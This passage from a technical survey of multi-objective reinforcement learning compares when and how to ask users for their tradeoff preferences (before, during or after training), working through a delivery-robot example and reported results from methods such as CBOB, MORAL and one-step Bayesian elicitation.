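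Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, also assume a known decision process and linear utility. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. In one version, the user compares two small sets of example runs, which may be easier to judge than two policies.

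*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) points out that these methods all take the objectives as given. If the user cares about something no objective measures, such as how noisy the delivery robot is, questions about the measured returns will not reveal it.

### Finding the right weights for a trained network

With a preference-conditioned policy, the user chooses a tradeoff by finding the right weights to feed into the network. Yang and colleagues tested whether they could find these weights by trial and error. After training, they gave the network a new task with hidden weights and a single score for each episode, equal to the weighted sum of its returns. They kept the network fixed, tried different weights as its input, and moved towards those that scored well.

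In the fruit tree problem with 64 fruits, each hidden task rewarded only one of the six nutrients. After 15 episodes, the search put a weight of 0.96 on protein when only protein counted, and 0.75 on vitamins when only vitamins counted. The results were worse in the video game Super Mario Bros., which had five objectives and allowed 100 episodes per task. The largest weight was on the right objective in only three of the five tasks, although Yang and colleagues describe the inferred weights as well aligned with the true ones. In the task that rewarded only defeating enemies, the search put 0.39 on collecting coins and 0.23 on defeating enemies.

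A computer supplied the scores in these tests. A person would have to rate 15 or 100 episodes on a consistent numerical scale, which is the kind of feedback Zintgraf and colleagues avoid.

Users could also set the weights themselves, but they should see the measured results before they decide. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained a conditioned policy to control traffic lights, with a weight that set the priority of bus delays relative to delays for all vehicles. They tried 11 weights at each of three junctions. At the New York junction, an average of 7.3 of the 11 gave results that no other weight beat, but at the Chicago junction only 2.9 did. A user who saw the Chicago results would not raise the weight on buses from 0.5 to 0.7, because this increased the average delay for other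 traffic from 58 to 65 seconds and buses did no better.

The same experiment suggests that late selection need not lead to poor policies. Adam and Schmidtner also trained 11 separate policies at each junction, one per weight, and gave each as many training steps as the conditioned policy had in total.

| Junction | Hypervolume, conditioned policy | Hypervolume, separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 96.1% | 95.7% |
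| Los Angeles | 89.6% | 88.6% |
| Chicago | 83.7% | 83.1% |

The conditioned policy matched the separate policies with one eleventh of their combined training. The separate policies used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialization. For language models, *Which Preferences to Train On?* similarly reports that one shared policy reached a front comparable to that of separately trained policies.

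### What a late answer can change

When the user chooses from a finished front, every option is an existing policy whose returns the learner has measured. Training never has to wait for the user. A mistake is also easy to correct. If the delivery robot's user picks C and later realizes that B would suit them better, B is still available with its full 20 units of training.

The drawback of asking late is that the answer cannot reduce the training shortfall. In Amsterdam, for instance, the signal setting that the experts would have liked best may not have been among the 256 that the researchers simulated.

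To reduce the shortfall, some of the budget has to remain when the user answers.

### One question shortly before the end

Ungredda, Branke and colleagues (2021), in *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, ask the user a single question shortly before the budget runs out. Their subject is engineering design, where each evaluation of a design may take a long simulation. The budget is a number of evaluations *B*, and the method keeps the last *p* of them until the user has answered:

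1. Spend *B* − *p* evaluations exploring the whole front, without any information about the user.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to each objective, so that it can predict the results of designs nobody has tested.
3. Search the predictions for non-dominated designs. This costs little because it involves no real evaluations, and it gives an almost continuous predicted front.
4. Ask the user to pick their favourite point on the predicted front.
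5. Infer the user's weights from that point, and spend the last *p* evaluations trying to reach or beat it.

When only a few dozen designs have been tested, the user's ideal design probably falls in a gap between them. The predicted front fills those gaps, so the user can say more precisely what they want.

The 2021 version assumes a Tchebycheff utility function, which judges a design by its worst weighted objective. The objectives are costs, so lower is better. A user's favourite point should have equal weighted costs, which gives the ratio of the weights:

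θ₁ / θ₂ = *f*₂ / *f*₁

If the user picks a point with costs of 2 and 6, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and both weighted costs are 1.5.

A single point seldom determines the weights exactly. The delivery robot's policy B, for instance, suits a whole range of weights. The follow-up, *Single Interaction Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Branke and colleagues, 2022), therefore keeps all the weights that would have led to the same choice. It scores each possible design *x* by its expected improvement, averaged over those weights:

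score(*x*) = E[ max(*U*(*x*, θ) − *u*\*(θ), 0) ]

Here *U*(*x*, θ) is the predicted utility of the design for a user with weights θ, and *u*\*(θ) is the utility of the best tested design for that user.

### How late the question should come

Asking early leaves more evaluations for acting on the answer, but the user chooses from a less accurate prediction. The experiments measured the result by opportunity cost, which is the training shortfall plus the selection error.

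The 2021 experiments used three artificial problems with two objectives each. Asking the user with one or two evaluations left gave better results than letting the user choose from the finished set. With a budget of 100 evaluations, the best time to ask was after about 80. *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* reports that with a budget of 40, it was better to wait until one evaluation was left, because the predicted front was less accurate.

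The 2022 experiments used three artificial problems and the design of a rocket injector, whose objectives were two temperatures and a distance. On all four problems, with a budget of 100, asking at any of a wide range of times before the end gave significantly better results than asking at the end. But on HOLE, an artificial problem whose front has two separate pieces, asking very early gave substantially worse results than asking at the end.

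Ungredda and colleagues tested whether the inaccurate prediction was the cause by rerunning the experiments and giving the algorithm the user's true weights instead of the user's pick. The algorithm then did best when it received the weights as early as possible. So early preference information is useful if it is correct, and the harm comes from asking users to choose from a poor prediction.

They also tried budgets of 20 and 200 evaluations. With 20, asking before the end helped little because the predicted front was never good. With 200, the gain was small on some problems because the finished set already contained something close to the user's ideal. On HOLE with a budget of 100, asking once after 80 evaluations led to almost as low an opportunity cost as doubling the budget to 200 and asking at the end.

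The simulated users in both papers always picked their true favourite from the front. Real users will make mistakes, especially with many objectives. Ungredda and colleagues expect choosing from a predicted front to take little extra effort with two or three objectives, because the user can look at a plot of it. The 11 objectives in Amsterdam would not fit in such a plot.

### When the prediction or the utility model is wrong

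The user may pick a point that no real design can reach. In the 2021 version, if the last evaluations find a design that beats the chosen point on every objective, that design becomes the user's new favourite. Otherwise, the user chooses again from the tested designs. The 2022 version returns the design with the highest expected utility without asking the user again. This kept the comparison fair, since users in both conditions answered one question, but Ungredda and colleagues say a second choice would probably improve the result.

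An unattainable point can still show which direction the user wants to go in, but it may disappoint them. Zintgraf and colleagues show users only achievable options, partly to avoid raising unrealistic expectations.

A wrong assumption about the utility function is more serious, because it misdirects the last evaluations. The 2022 paper tested this with users whose utility function was linear while the algorithm assumed a Tchebycheff one. The results were substantially worse, even when the user chose at the end, because the same assumption had guided the whole search. On two of the four problems, asking earlier was never significantly better than asking at the end.

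To reduce this risk, Ungredda and colleagues let the algorithm consider both utility functions. After the user chooses, it gives each function a probability proportional to how many of its weights would have led to that choice. Asking before the end then helped on all four problems, though less than when the algorithm assumed the right function from the start.

### The same schedule for a robot

None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning, but the schedule is easy to apply to it. Suppose the delivery robot's learner divides 80 of its 100 units evenly among the policies, giving each 16. The user then picks B, which gets the remaining 20 units, for a total of 36. B would have 20 if the user chose after training, and it had 68 in the earlier example, where the user answered two questions after 40 units.

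Asking late helps B less, but it is safer. If the user picks C by mistake, B has 16 units instead of 20, and the user can still switch to it. The learner would also need a substitute for the predicted front. PGMORL's estimates of how each policy would improve with more training might work, although they failed for policies that stall for a long time before improving.

### Fine-tuning a general policy

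The learner can also spend the first part of its training budget on a single policy that adapts quickly, then fine-tune it once the weights are known. *Meta-Learning for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, 2018) calls this a meta-policy. During training, the learner repeatedly draws random sets of weights and briefly trains a copy of the meta-policy on each. It then updates the meta-policy using the copies' experience, so that brief training becomes enough for any weights. *MIRACL* (2026) uses the same idea for supply chains.

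Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning a meta-policy with training 30 policies from scratch, each for different weights. On a simulated humanoid with five objectives, training from scratch took 4,000 iterations per policy, or 120,000 in total. The meta-policy reached a similar front after about 105,600 iterations, and another 30,000 improved the hypervolume by almost 10%. Fine-tuning also gave a better front on a four-legged robot, with a hypervolume of 104,000 versus 86,200. On a simple robot arm, training from scratch did better, with a hypervolume of 13.8 versus 10.0.

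These totals are for 30 tradeoffs, but a single user needs only one. On the humanoid, the meta-policy took 103,500 iterations, and each fine-tuned policy took only 70 more. If the user could state their weights beforehand, training one policy from scratch would take 4,000 iterations, about a twenty-sixth as many. Using the meta-policy takes fewer iterations overall only with 27 or more tradeoffs. On the four-legged robot, by the same accounting, the meta-policy alone took 75,000 iterations, more than the 60,000 it took to train all 30 policies from scratch.

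Fine-tuning may still produce a better policy for a single user. According to Chen and colleagues, a humanoid trained from scratch mainly to save energy will most likely learn to fall over. The meta-policy can already walk, so fine-tuning can reduce its energy use while it keeps walking.

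## What goes wrong when users are asked too early

Early in training, the learner may draw the wrong conclusion from a user's answer, even if the user answers honestly and carefully. The delivery robot example favored asking right at the start, because policy B got more training the earlier the user answered, but it assumed that the learner drew the right conclusion from each answer.

Careless answers are probably a smaller problem than true answers can be. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that question simulated users during an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of solutions and breeds new ones from the best. All three methods worked fairly well despite random errors in the answers.

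### Answers about unfinished policies

Suppose that after 8 units of training each, B has reached only (4, 1) and C only (3, 3). Call these unfinished policies B′ and C′. B′ is worth 1 + 3*w* to the user and C′ is worth 3, so the user prefers B′ only if *w* is above 2/3. The finished policies tie at *w* = 0.6.

A user with *w* = 0.66 therefore picks C′, which has a utility of 3, over B′, which has 2.98. If the learner treats this as a choice between the finished policies, it drops B. The user then ends up with C, which has a utility of 7, although B would have given 7.3.

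The loss is small here and affects only users with *w* between 0.6 and 2/3. It grows if one policy is slower to improve. If B had reached only (2, 1), C′ would be better on both objectives and every user would pick it. That answer would give no information about *w*, but a learner that inferred *w* < 0.6 from it would drop both A and B. A user with *w* = 0.8 would then get 7 instead of 8. Such uneven progress does happen, for instance with the simulated walker's fastest policies.

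*Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Guo, 2024) presents CBOB, a method that asks users to compare pairs of policies during training. In preliminary experiments, Li and Guo found that asking from the beginning was ineffective. They attribute this to the first policies being so far from the front that they can mislead the user.

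### Users whose utility has another form

Now suppose the user wants as much speed as possible, as long as the energy saved is at least 3. This user also picks C′, because B′ saves too little energy. A learner that assumes linear utility, and starts with every *w* equally likely, concludes that *w* lies between 0 and 2/3, with a mean of 1/3. At that weight D is the best policy, with a utility of 7.33 compared with 7 for C, so the learner trains D. The user gets a speed of 4, even though B has a speed of 9 and saves enough energy.

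The learner has recorded the answer correctly, since the user does prefer (3, 3) to (4, 1), but it draws the wrong conclusions about other return vectors. A later answer may reveal the error. The same user would pick (8, 3) over (7, 5), which under linear utility means that *w* is above 2/3. No weights fit both answers, so either the user made a mistake or the linear assumption is wrong. Quadt and colleagues left several well-known methods out of their comparison because those methods cannot handle inconsistent answers.

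Minimum requirements are common in practice. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes brachytherapy, which treats a tumour with a radiation source placed inside the body. A clinician planning the treatment might aim to cover more than 95% of the tumour and accept no less than 90%, while keeping the dose to the bladder below 513 centigrays if possible and below 601 in any case. A weighted sum cannot express such limits, because enough extra tumour coverage would always make up for a higher bladder dose.

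Quadt and colleagues compared three methods on simulated users, including two types who barely accept gains on one objective as compensation for falling below a reference level on another. One method, DT-EMOA, learns only from the differences between two solutions, so it treats a one-point gain the same wherever it occurs. When the researchers ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 by the best solution each found, DT-EMOA averaged 2.92 and 2.89 for these two types, close to last, and between 2.47 and 2.62 for the other types. The researchers' own method, which learns from the solutions' actual values, averaged 1.17 and 1.21 for the two demanding types.

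A wrong assumption does less damage when little training is left for it to misdirect. *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* found that asking users one evaluation before the end gave better results than asking at the end, even when the algorithm assumed the wrong utility function, though the benefit seemed slightly smaller than with the right one.

### Preferences that form while people choose

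Research on decision making suggests that people often have no fixed utility function before they are asked, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the user has one and the learner misunderstood it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a view, which emerged from two decades of experiments, that people often construct their preferences while answering and that equivalent ways of asking lead to systematically different answers. For example, people may choose one gamble over another but offer more money for the rejected one when they price the two separately (Griffin, Liu and Khan, 2005).

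The closest evidence on tradeoff weights comes from Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*. They asked 80 students to rate how desirable various job features were, and how important commute, office, holidays and salary were to them. The students then saw two job offers. One had a short commute and a private office, and the other had a higher salary and more holiday. The experimenters also placed one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull one, and switched the locations for half the students.

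Most students chose the job in the lively area. Afterwards, they rated that job's other features as more desirable than before, and the rejected job's features as less desirable. Their importance ratings for commute, office and holidays also shifted in favour of the chosen job, but those for salary did not. The job's location had therefore indirectly changed how much weight students gave to features such as the commute.

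A second experiment tested whether the shift happens before people commit. Another 80 students saw two offers without the difference in location and were told to wait before deciding because one company might be bought out. Simon and colleagues combined desirability and importance into a score on which negative values favoured the job with the higher salary. Among students who later chose that job, the score went from −0.11 to −0.23 during the wait, and to −0.27 after they decided. Among those who chose the other job, it hardly changed during the wait, from 0.07 to 0.08. The evidence for an early shift is therefore weaker than the evidence for an overall shift. Each student took part in a single session, so the experiments did not test whether the new weights would last through days of training.

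Users may also change their minds simply because they learn what is possible. Chen and colleagues describe clinicians who lower their target for tumour coverage after seeing that every plan meeting it brings the bladder dose close to the limit. *Integration of Preferences in Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization* (2017) shows an optimization run in which the user first names a target far from the front, then adjusts it after seeing the results of 200 rounds of search. The user is satisfied after the third cycle.

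The same could happen to the robot's user. If they have seen only B′ and C′, they don't know that a robot can score 7 on both objectives. Once they find out, they might raise their minimum for energy saved from 3 to 6, which would change their best policy from B to C. Their first answer was true when they gave it, but the learner should no longer use it to decide what to train.

This research only partly supports waiting. If people construct their preferences from the options they are shown, a choice from a finished front also depends on which policies they see and how the question is asked. But those policies are real options once training is finished, and the user won't discover later that something much better was possible.

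### Training that settles too soon

Narrowing training to the tradeoffs a user prefers can make the training worse, even if the user's utility is stable and linear and their answer is perfect. Reinforcement learning can get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although much better policies exist. The energy-saving humanoid that learns to fall over is an example. Training for other tradeoffs as well can help it escape.

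Li and Guo found that CBOB was prone to local optima when they trained only on the weights that looked promising. In *Does Preference Always Help?*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied evolutionary search algorithms guided by a target value for each objective. They found that this guidance does not always lead to the solutions the user wants, especially if the user sets an unsuitable target. They also noted that a search confined to one region may lose diversity and converge somewhere unexpected.

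Quadt and colleagues measured what users lose when a search concentrates on a region of interest. They compared their three methods with NSGA, a standard evolutionary algorithm that searches for the whole front without asking the user any questions. Their methods began with a general phase, followed by four rounds of questions with 100 generations of guided search after each. The table shows the median change in the user's utility relative to NSGA, for the best and the average solution in the final population.

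| Method | Objectives | Best solution | Average solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-PBO-NSGA | 4 | 7% worse | 41% better |
| PBO-R-NSGA-III | 4 | 76% worse | 48% better |
| DT-EMOA | 4 | 131% worse | 43% better |
| DT-PBO-NSGA | 5 | 22% worse | 34% better |
| PBO-R-NSGA-III | 5 | 109% worse | 53% better |
| DT-EMOA | 5 | 184% worse | 43% better |

Guided search found many fairly good solutions but missed the best one. The region of interest was often nearly right, but a small error was enough to exclude the user's favourite. DT-PBO-NSGA, the researchers' own method, did better because it narrowed the search more cautiously and kept a wider range of solutions. The percentages probably make the harm look larger than it was. The score measures how far a solution falls short of the ideal, and NSGA's best solution was usually close to it, so a large percentage difference can be small in absolute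 terms. Still, a user who will deploy only one policy cares about the best solution, not the average.

### What can be undone

The most drastic way to narrow the search is to commit to one policy. If *w* is fixed at 0.5 and only C is trained, a user with *w* = 0.9 gets a utility of 7 from C instead of 9 from A. Training C for longer cannot recover those 2 units. If all values of *w* are equally likely, the best policy for each user gives 8 on average, so the average loss from committing to C is 1.

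Asking a question doesn't commit the learner to anything, because it can keep the answer, add later ones, and revise its estimate of the utility function at any time. If the user's utility function is fixed, "I prefer (3, 3) to (4, 1)" stays true however much the policies improve. The learner should therefore store the return vectors the user compared, not just the names of the policies, since "C beats B" becomes false for the user with *w* = 0.66 once both policies are finished.

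Training decisions are harder to reverse because they use up the budget. Suppose the learner wrongly drops B after 8 units, with 60 units of the budget left.

| When the learner discovers the mistake | Units B can still reach |
|---|---|
| After 30 more units, with B saved | 38 |
| After 30 more units, with B deleted | 30 |
| After all 60 units, with B saved | 8 |

Without any questions, B would have had 20 units. Dropping B does no lasting harm if the learner notices in time, but otherwise leaves the user much worse off. These two cases are harder to tell apart with a preference-conditioned policy, because there is no separate B to save. Further training on a narrow range of preference weights changes the network that also produces B's behaviour, and may degrade that behaviour. Saving a copy of the network before narrowing the range guards against this.

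### Safeguards and their costs

The usual precaution against poor early policies is a seeding phase, in which the learner trains over the whole range of tradeoffs before it asks the user anything. There is little agreement on how long this phase should last. Li and Guo seed their robots for 5% of the training steps, while the general phase in Quadt and colleagues' experiments took between 43% and 83% of all generations, depending on the problem. In the robot example, each extra unit of seeding per policy adds five units in total, three of which go to C, D and E, policies that a user with *w* = 0.7 will never run. Seeding can reasonably stop once the weight at which neighbouring policies tie has almost stopped changing. In the example, this weight moves from 2/3 to 0.6.

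Seeding does not help if the user's preferences change later or the assumed utility function is wrong. To handle these cases, the learner has to keep training some policies outside the region of interest. If it reserves a fifth of the remaining 60 units for A and B, which it would otherwise drop, each of them reaches 14 units instead of 8, while C, D and E each reach 24 instead of 28. Li and Guo found that a similar reserve helped on the simulated walker but made no difference on the half-cheetah.

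Exploration can also inform the user. The 2017 optimization method keeps a few search directions at the edges of the front so users can see its overall shape and adjust their targets. Chen and colleagues search beyond the user's stated limits for good solutions the user may have overlooked. They report that, in a study where people chose images for magazine covers, the system made users more confident in their decisions. The extra search takes computation and gives users more options to look at.

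Keeping old policies takes fewer resources, since they only need to be stored. Quadt and colleagues' method maintains an archive that covers the whole front and is twice as large as the population it is improving. When the user's preferences shift, the method merges the two and can resume from solutions near the new region. The archive also supplies solutions from other regions for later questions. In reinforcement learning, though, a stored policy doesn't improve after its training stops, so switching to B at the end is of little use if B has had only 8 units of training.

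The learner can also require a stronger reason before dropping a policy. *ParetoChat* (2026) mentions a 2018 method that narrows the search with preference cones, which need only the mild assumption that a blend of two return vectors is never worse for the user than the worse of the two. Suppose the user prefers the finished C, at (7, 7), to the finished B, at (9, 4). The line from C through B continues to (10, 2.5). If the user preferred that point to B, then B would be a blend of two points that are both better than it, which the assumption rules out. So (10, 2.5) is no better than B, and A, at (10, 0), is no better than (10, 2.5). The learner can therefore drop A and B without knowing anything else about the user's utility.

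The assumption holds for the user who needs at least 3 for energy saved. It fails for the user in the earlier example who collects a subsidy when energy saved reaches 10, so cones are not completely safe either.

The table shows how the learner's caution affects what it can do with the early answer, "C′ is better than B′". Each policy has already received 8 units, and the learner divides the remaining 60 evenly among the policies it keeps.

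| What the learner assumes | Policies dropped | Final units for each policy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, and the answer applies to the finished B and C | A, B | 28 |
| Linear utility, and the answer applies to (4, 1) and (3, 3) | A | 23 |
| Blends are never worse than the worse option, and the answer applies to (4, 1) and (3, 3) | None | 20 |

Under the weakest assumption, asking the user early saves no training, because no point on the line from C′ through B′ dominates any of the finished policies. Asking the same question about the finished policies would have ruled out two of them.

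A compromise is to accept a small loss with a known limit. If utility is linear and *w* is below 2/3, the user loses at most 0.33 from dropping B as well as A, and at most 1 from dropping E. Keeping only C and D would give each of them 38 units. The largest loss a decision could cause a user is called the maximum regret, and *RIGA* (2023), an interactive genetic algorithm, uses regret to select its questions. The limit's reliability depends on the utility model. A user who wants speed and at least 3 for energy saved would get C, with a speed of 7 instead of 9, even though the linear model limits the loss from dropping A and B to 0.33.

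## How answers given during training narrow the search

Li and Guo's method, CBOB, asks users questions during training and uses several of these safeguards, including a seeding phase and some training reserved for exploration. The 2024 preprint describes the algorithm in full. A later version of the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, with the method renamed PBMORL.

### One round of asking and training

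Most of the tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with robots that walk, hop, run and swim. CBOB trains for 8 million steps on each task. During the first 400,000, called the seeding phase, it trains a separate policy for each set of weights on an even grid, with 6 policies for two objectives and 21 for three. Li and Guo added this phase because asking questions from the start had proved ineffective.

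Forty questions follow, one per round, or about one every 190,000 steps. Each round goes like this:

1. Show the user two policies and ask which is better.
2. Update a model of the user's utility function.
3. Rank the policies by predicted utility, with a bonus for uncertainty. Keep the best ones, with their weights, as 80% of the next set.
4. Generate many evenly spaced weights and pull each one towards the nearest weights among the kept policies.
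5. Fill the other 20% of the set by drawing some of these pulled weights at random. Each starts from a copy of a kept policy.
6. Train every policy in the set on its own weights.

For the first few questions, CBOB picks the two policies at random. After that, it gives each policy a score and shows the user the top two:

score(π) = μ(π) + α √(σ(π) × *n* / *n*_π)

Here μ is the policy's predicted utility, σ is the variance of that prediction, *n* is the number of questions so far, *n*_π is the number that included this policy, and α sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose α = 1 and the user has answered 10 questions. A policy with a predicted utility of 2 and a variance of 0.2 that appeared in five questions scores 2.63. A second policy has a predicted utility of 1.5, but its variance is 0.4 and it appeared in one question, so it scores 3.5 and ranks higher.

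Scoring policies one at a time is quick, but the top two may be so similar that asking the user to compare them adds little information. In the delivery robot example, the most useful first question compared B with D, which differ a lot.

The utility model is a Gaussian process, as in Zintgraf and colleagues' procedure for finished fronts. It allows for mistakes, so a single careless answer doesn't outweigh all the others. If two policies differ in utility by 1 on the model's scale, the model assigns a 76% probability to the user picking the better one. If they differ by 2, the probability is 92%.

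### How far one answer moves the weights

The pull in step 4 uses a simple formula:

*w*_new = *w* + η(*w*_ref − *w*)

*w*_ref is the nearest set of weights among the kept policies, and η is the fraction of the distance to move. With η = 0.5, the weights (0.2, 0.8) move halfway towards (0.7, 0.3):

- first weight: 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.45
- second weight: 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.55

The new weights still sum to one. For the delivery robot, with speed as the first objective, the change moves training from weights at which D and E tie to weights at which C is best.

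If 0.7 were the only speed weight left among the kept policies, the pull would move the evenly spaced weights from the range 0 to 1 into the range 0.35 to 0.85. New training could still reach A, B, C and D, but not E. The exploratory 20% is therefore only a partial safeguard, because the pull also moves these weights towards the user's apparent preference.

It takes several rounds to narrow the search this far. Suppose the robot's learner has six policies, with speed weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the first answer suggests that the user cares about speed. Keeping 80% means dropping about one policy, probably the one at 0. An evenly spaced weight of 0 then moves only to 0.1, where E is still the best policy. A single misleading answer does much less damage than in the earlier example, where the learner dropped two or three policies at once, but a correct answer also frees less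 training.

### Results against methods that never ask

Each simulated user in the main experiments wanted one objective above all, such as speed or height on the hopper. Li and Guo set a goal of 10,000 on that objective, which no policy reached, and measured each policy's distance from the goal. The published distances appear to be in thousands. The table converts them to returns on the preferred objective, so higher is better.

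| Task and preferred objective | Best policy: CBOB | PGMORL | RA | Average policy: CBOB | PGMORL | RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-v2, height | 5,413 | 3,840 | 5,097 | 5,028 | 2,695 | 4,090 |
| Hopper-v2, speed | 3,779 | 3,256 | 3,533 | 3,701 | 3,109 | 2,730 |
| Humanoid, speed | 7,638 | 6,204 | 5,281 | 7,417 | 4,934 | 4,217 |
| Walker, speed | 1,952 | 1,811 | 1,703 | 1,884 | 1,130 | 890 |
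| HalfCheetah, speed | 2,459 | 2,446 | 2,458 | 2,458 | 1,416 | 1,417 |
| HalfCheetah, energy | 2,500 | 2,494 | 2,496 | 2,492 | 2,271 | 2,330 |

PGMORL is the prediction-guided method described earlier, and RA trains a separate policy for each set of weights. Neither method queries the user. All methods had the same number of training steps, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

On Hopper-v2, for the user who wanted height, CBOB's best policy earned a return 6% higher than RA's and 41% higher than PGMORL's. For the user who wanted speed, the gains were 7% and 16%. On HalfCheetah, the methods' best policies performed practically the same, so the user's forty answers brought almost no improvement.

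The average policy improved on every task in the table, but this result is weaker than it looks because a method that covers the whole front has to include policies that a user with one dominant preference will dislike. These policies lower the method's average, however good its best policy is. Li and Guo call the difference expected. A better average mainly helps a user who has to search through the final set.

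These users are also unusually easy to serve without questions. An even grid of weights normally includes the extremes, so a method that never asks already trains a policy for someone who only wants speed. Questions could help a user with *w* = 0.7 more, because that weight might fall between two grid points. Li and Guo also tested users who gave one objective about 70% of the weight, though they show these results only as plots. CBOB generally found policies with a milder bias towards the preferred objective, but on a four-legged robot called Ant, its policies leaned further towards the less preferred one.

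Someone who wants only speed could also say so before training. Li and Guo argue that this would not work well, because the weights this user would give always fell outside the region of interest CBOB found. One possible reason is that training on a single objective can get stuck in a local optimum.

The tests also included a system of three microgrids, which are small local power networks. Training on this system took 4 million steps, with only 40,000 for seeding. CBOB's policies completely dominated those of MOIA, an evolutionary algorithm designed for this problem. MOIA uses neither questions nor reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows their combined effect.

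The 2026 version adds a simulated four-legged robot. According to Li and Guo's later account, comparing pairs of behaviours led to a gait that resembled a running dog and was more natural and energy-efficient than those of existing methods. If the utility model still takes only return vectors as input, as it did in 2024, it can distinguish a dog-like gait from other gaits only if they score differently on the measured objectives.

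### Results against methods that use preferences at other times

Li and Guo also compared CBOB with methods that take the user's preferences before or after training. MOMPO receives them before training. The meta-policy of Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues adapts after training through a short fine-tuning phase, while Yang and colleagues' network adapts by taking the preference weights as an input. The table again shows the return on the preferred objective.

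| Task and preferred objective | CBOB | Meta-policy | Yang and colleagues' network | MOMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-v2, height | 5,413 | 5,070 | 58 | 1,417 |
| Hopper-v2, speed | 3,779 | 3,596 | 338 | 3,172 |
| Humanoid, speed | 7,638 | 1,321 | 446 | 708 |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 2,459 | 2,248 | 1,257 | 2,047 |

CBOB had or tied for the best score in every test. Li and Guo conclude that asking during training beats asking beforehand, but their results don't isolate the effect of timing. PGMORL never asks users about tradeoffs and still reached 6,204 on the humanoid, far above the meta-policy and MOMPO. The low scores on the humanoid must come largely from how poorly those algorithms learned to control the robot. Yang and colleagues' network seems to have barely learned the hopper task.

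Comparing CBOB with the meta-policy on the hopper gives a fairer idea of the possible gain. The meta-policy learned the user's preferences only after general training, but it was within 7% of CBOB on height and 5% on speed.

### What CBOB's advantage depends on

Li and Guo changed one part of CBOB at a time, including the number of questions, which they set to 10, 20 and 40. Going from 20 to 40 brought no significant improvement. For users who cared about energy, cutting the number to 10 made no difference on HalfCheetah but made results much worse on the walker.

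The choice of utility model mattered much more. One variant replaced the Gaussian process with a ranking support vector machine, a standard method for learning to sort items, and another learned weights directly. Both did worse than the original on most tasks. For the hopper user who wanted height, the best policy's return fell from 5,413 to 1,649 with the ranking method and to 78 with learned weights. RA reached 5,097 without questions, so asking questions with a poor utility model can give far worse results than not asking. But on the microgrid problem, the best policies from all three versions were equally good.

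The 80/20 split between kept and exploratory policies also mattered on the walker. The table shows the best policy's return for the user who wanted speed.

| Kept policies | Exploratory policies | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,388 |
| 80% | 20% | 1,952 |
| 50% | 50% | 1,377 |
| 20% | 80% | 1,487 |

PGMORL reached 1,811 on the same task, so CBOB beat it only with the 80/20 split. More exploration should make CBOB behave more like a method that never asks the user, but a 50/50 split did no better than no exploration. On HalfCheetah and a swimming robot, the split made little difference. A designer could not easily tune the split for a new user, because each trial would require a full training run and a new set of answers from that user.

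CBOB trains every policy on a weighted sum of the objectives. Li and Guo replaced the weighted sum with a Tchebycheff function in the seeding phase and got similar results. They attribute this to the fronts of their test problems bulging outward everywhere, so the experiment doesn't show how CBOB would handle a front that curves inward in places. None of these ablations varied the length of the seeding phase, so they don't show how early the first question could safely come.

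### Steering one policy with a distribution over weights

CBOB maintains a set of policies throughout. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, train a single policy and let the answers change the weights it trains on. They first learn some of the objectives from demonstrations, such as recordings of an agent helping people. The learner then starts with all tradeoff weights equally likely and repeats three steps:

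1. Train the policy for a while on the average of the weights, counting likelier weights more heavily.
2. Show the user two runs of the current policy and ask which is better.
3. Update the probability of each set of weights.

The update assumes that users make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is large:

P(user prefers run 1) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(*u*₁ − *u*₂)})

In the delivery robot example, suppose *w* can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with equal probability. The user compares a run that scores (9, 4), like B, with one that scores (7, 7), like C, and prefers the first. B's utility minus C's is 5*w* − 3.

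| *w* | Chance that this user prefers B | Probability before the answer | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.9% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| 0.8 | 73.1% | 33.3% | 59.5% |

The average *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.65, so the learner stops training towards C and starts training towards B. It has not ruled anything out, so if the answer was a mistake, a few more answers can move the average back, but the policy will have trained towards the wrong tradeoff in the meantime.

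The size of the rewards affects how far an answer shifts the learner's probabilities. If all scores were ten times as large, the same answer would raise the probability of *w* = 0.8 to over 99%. One mistaken answer could then nearly rule out the user's true weights. To limit this, Peschl and colleagues divide each learned reward by the total a policy collects when it imitates that reward's demonstrator.

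MORAL tries to ask about the pair of runs whose comparison is hardest to predict, ideally one where each run has a 50% chance of being preferred. Such a question is often useful because either answer makes some weights much less likely. But two identical runs also have a 50% chance each, and comparing them would give no information about the weights.

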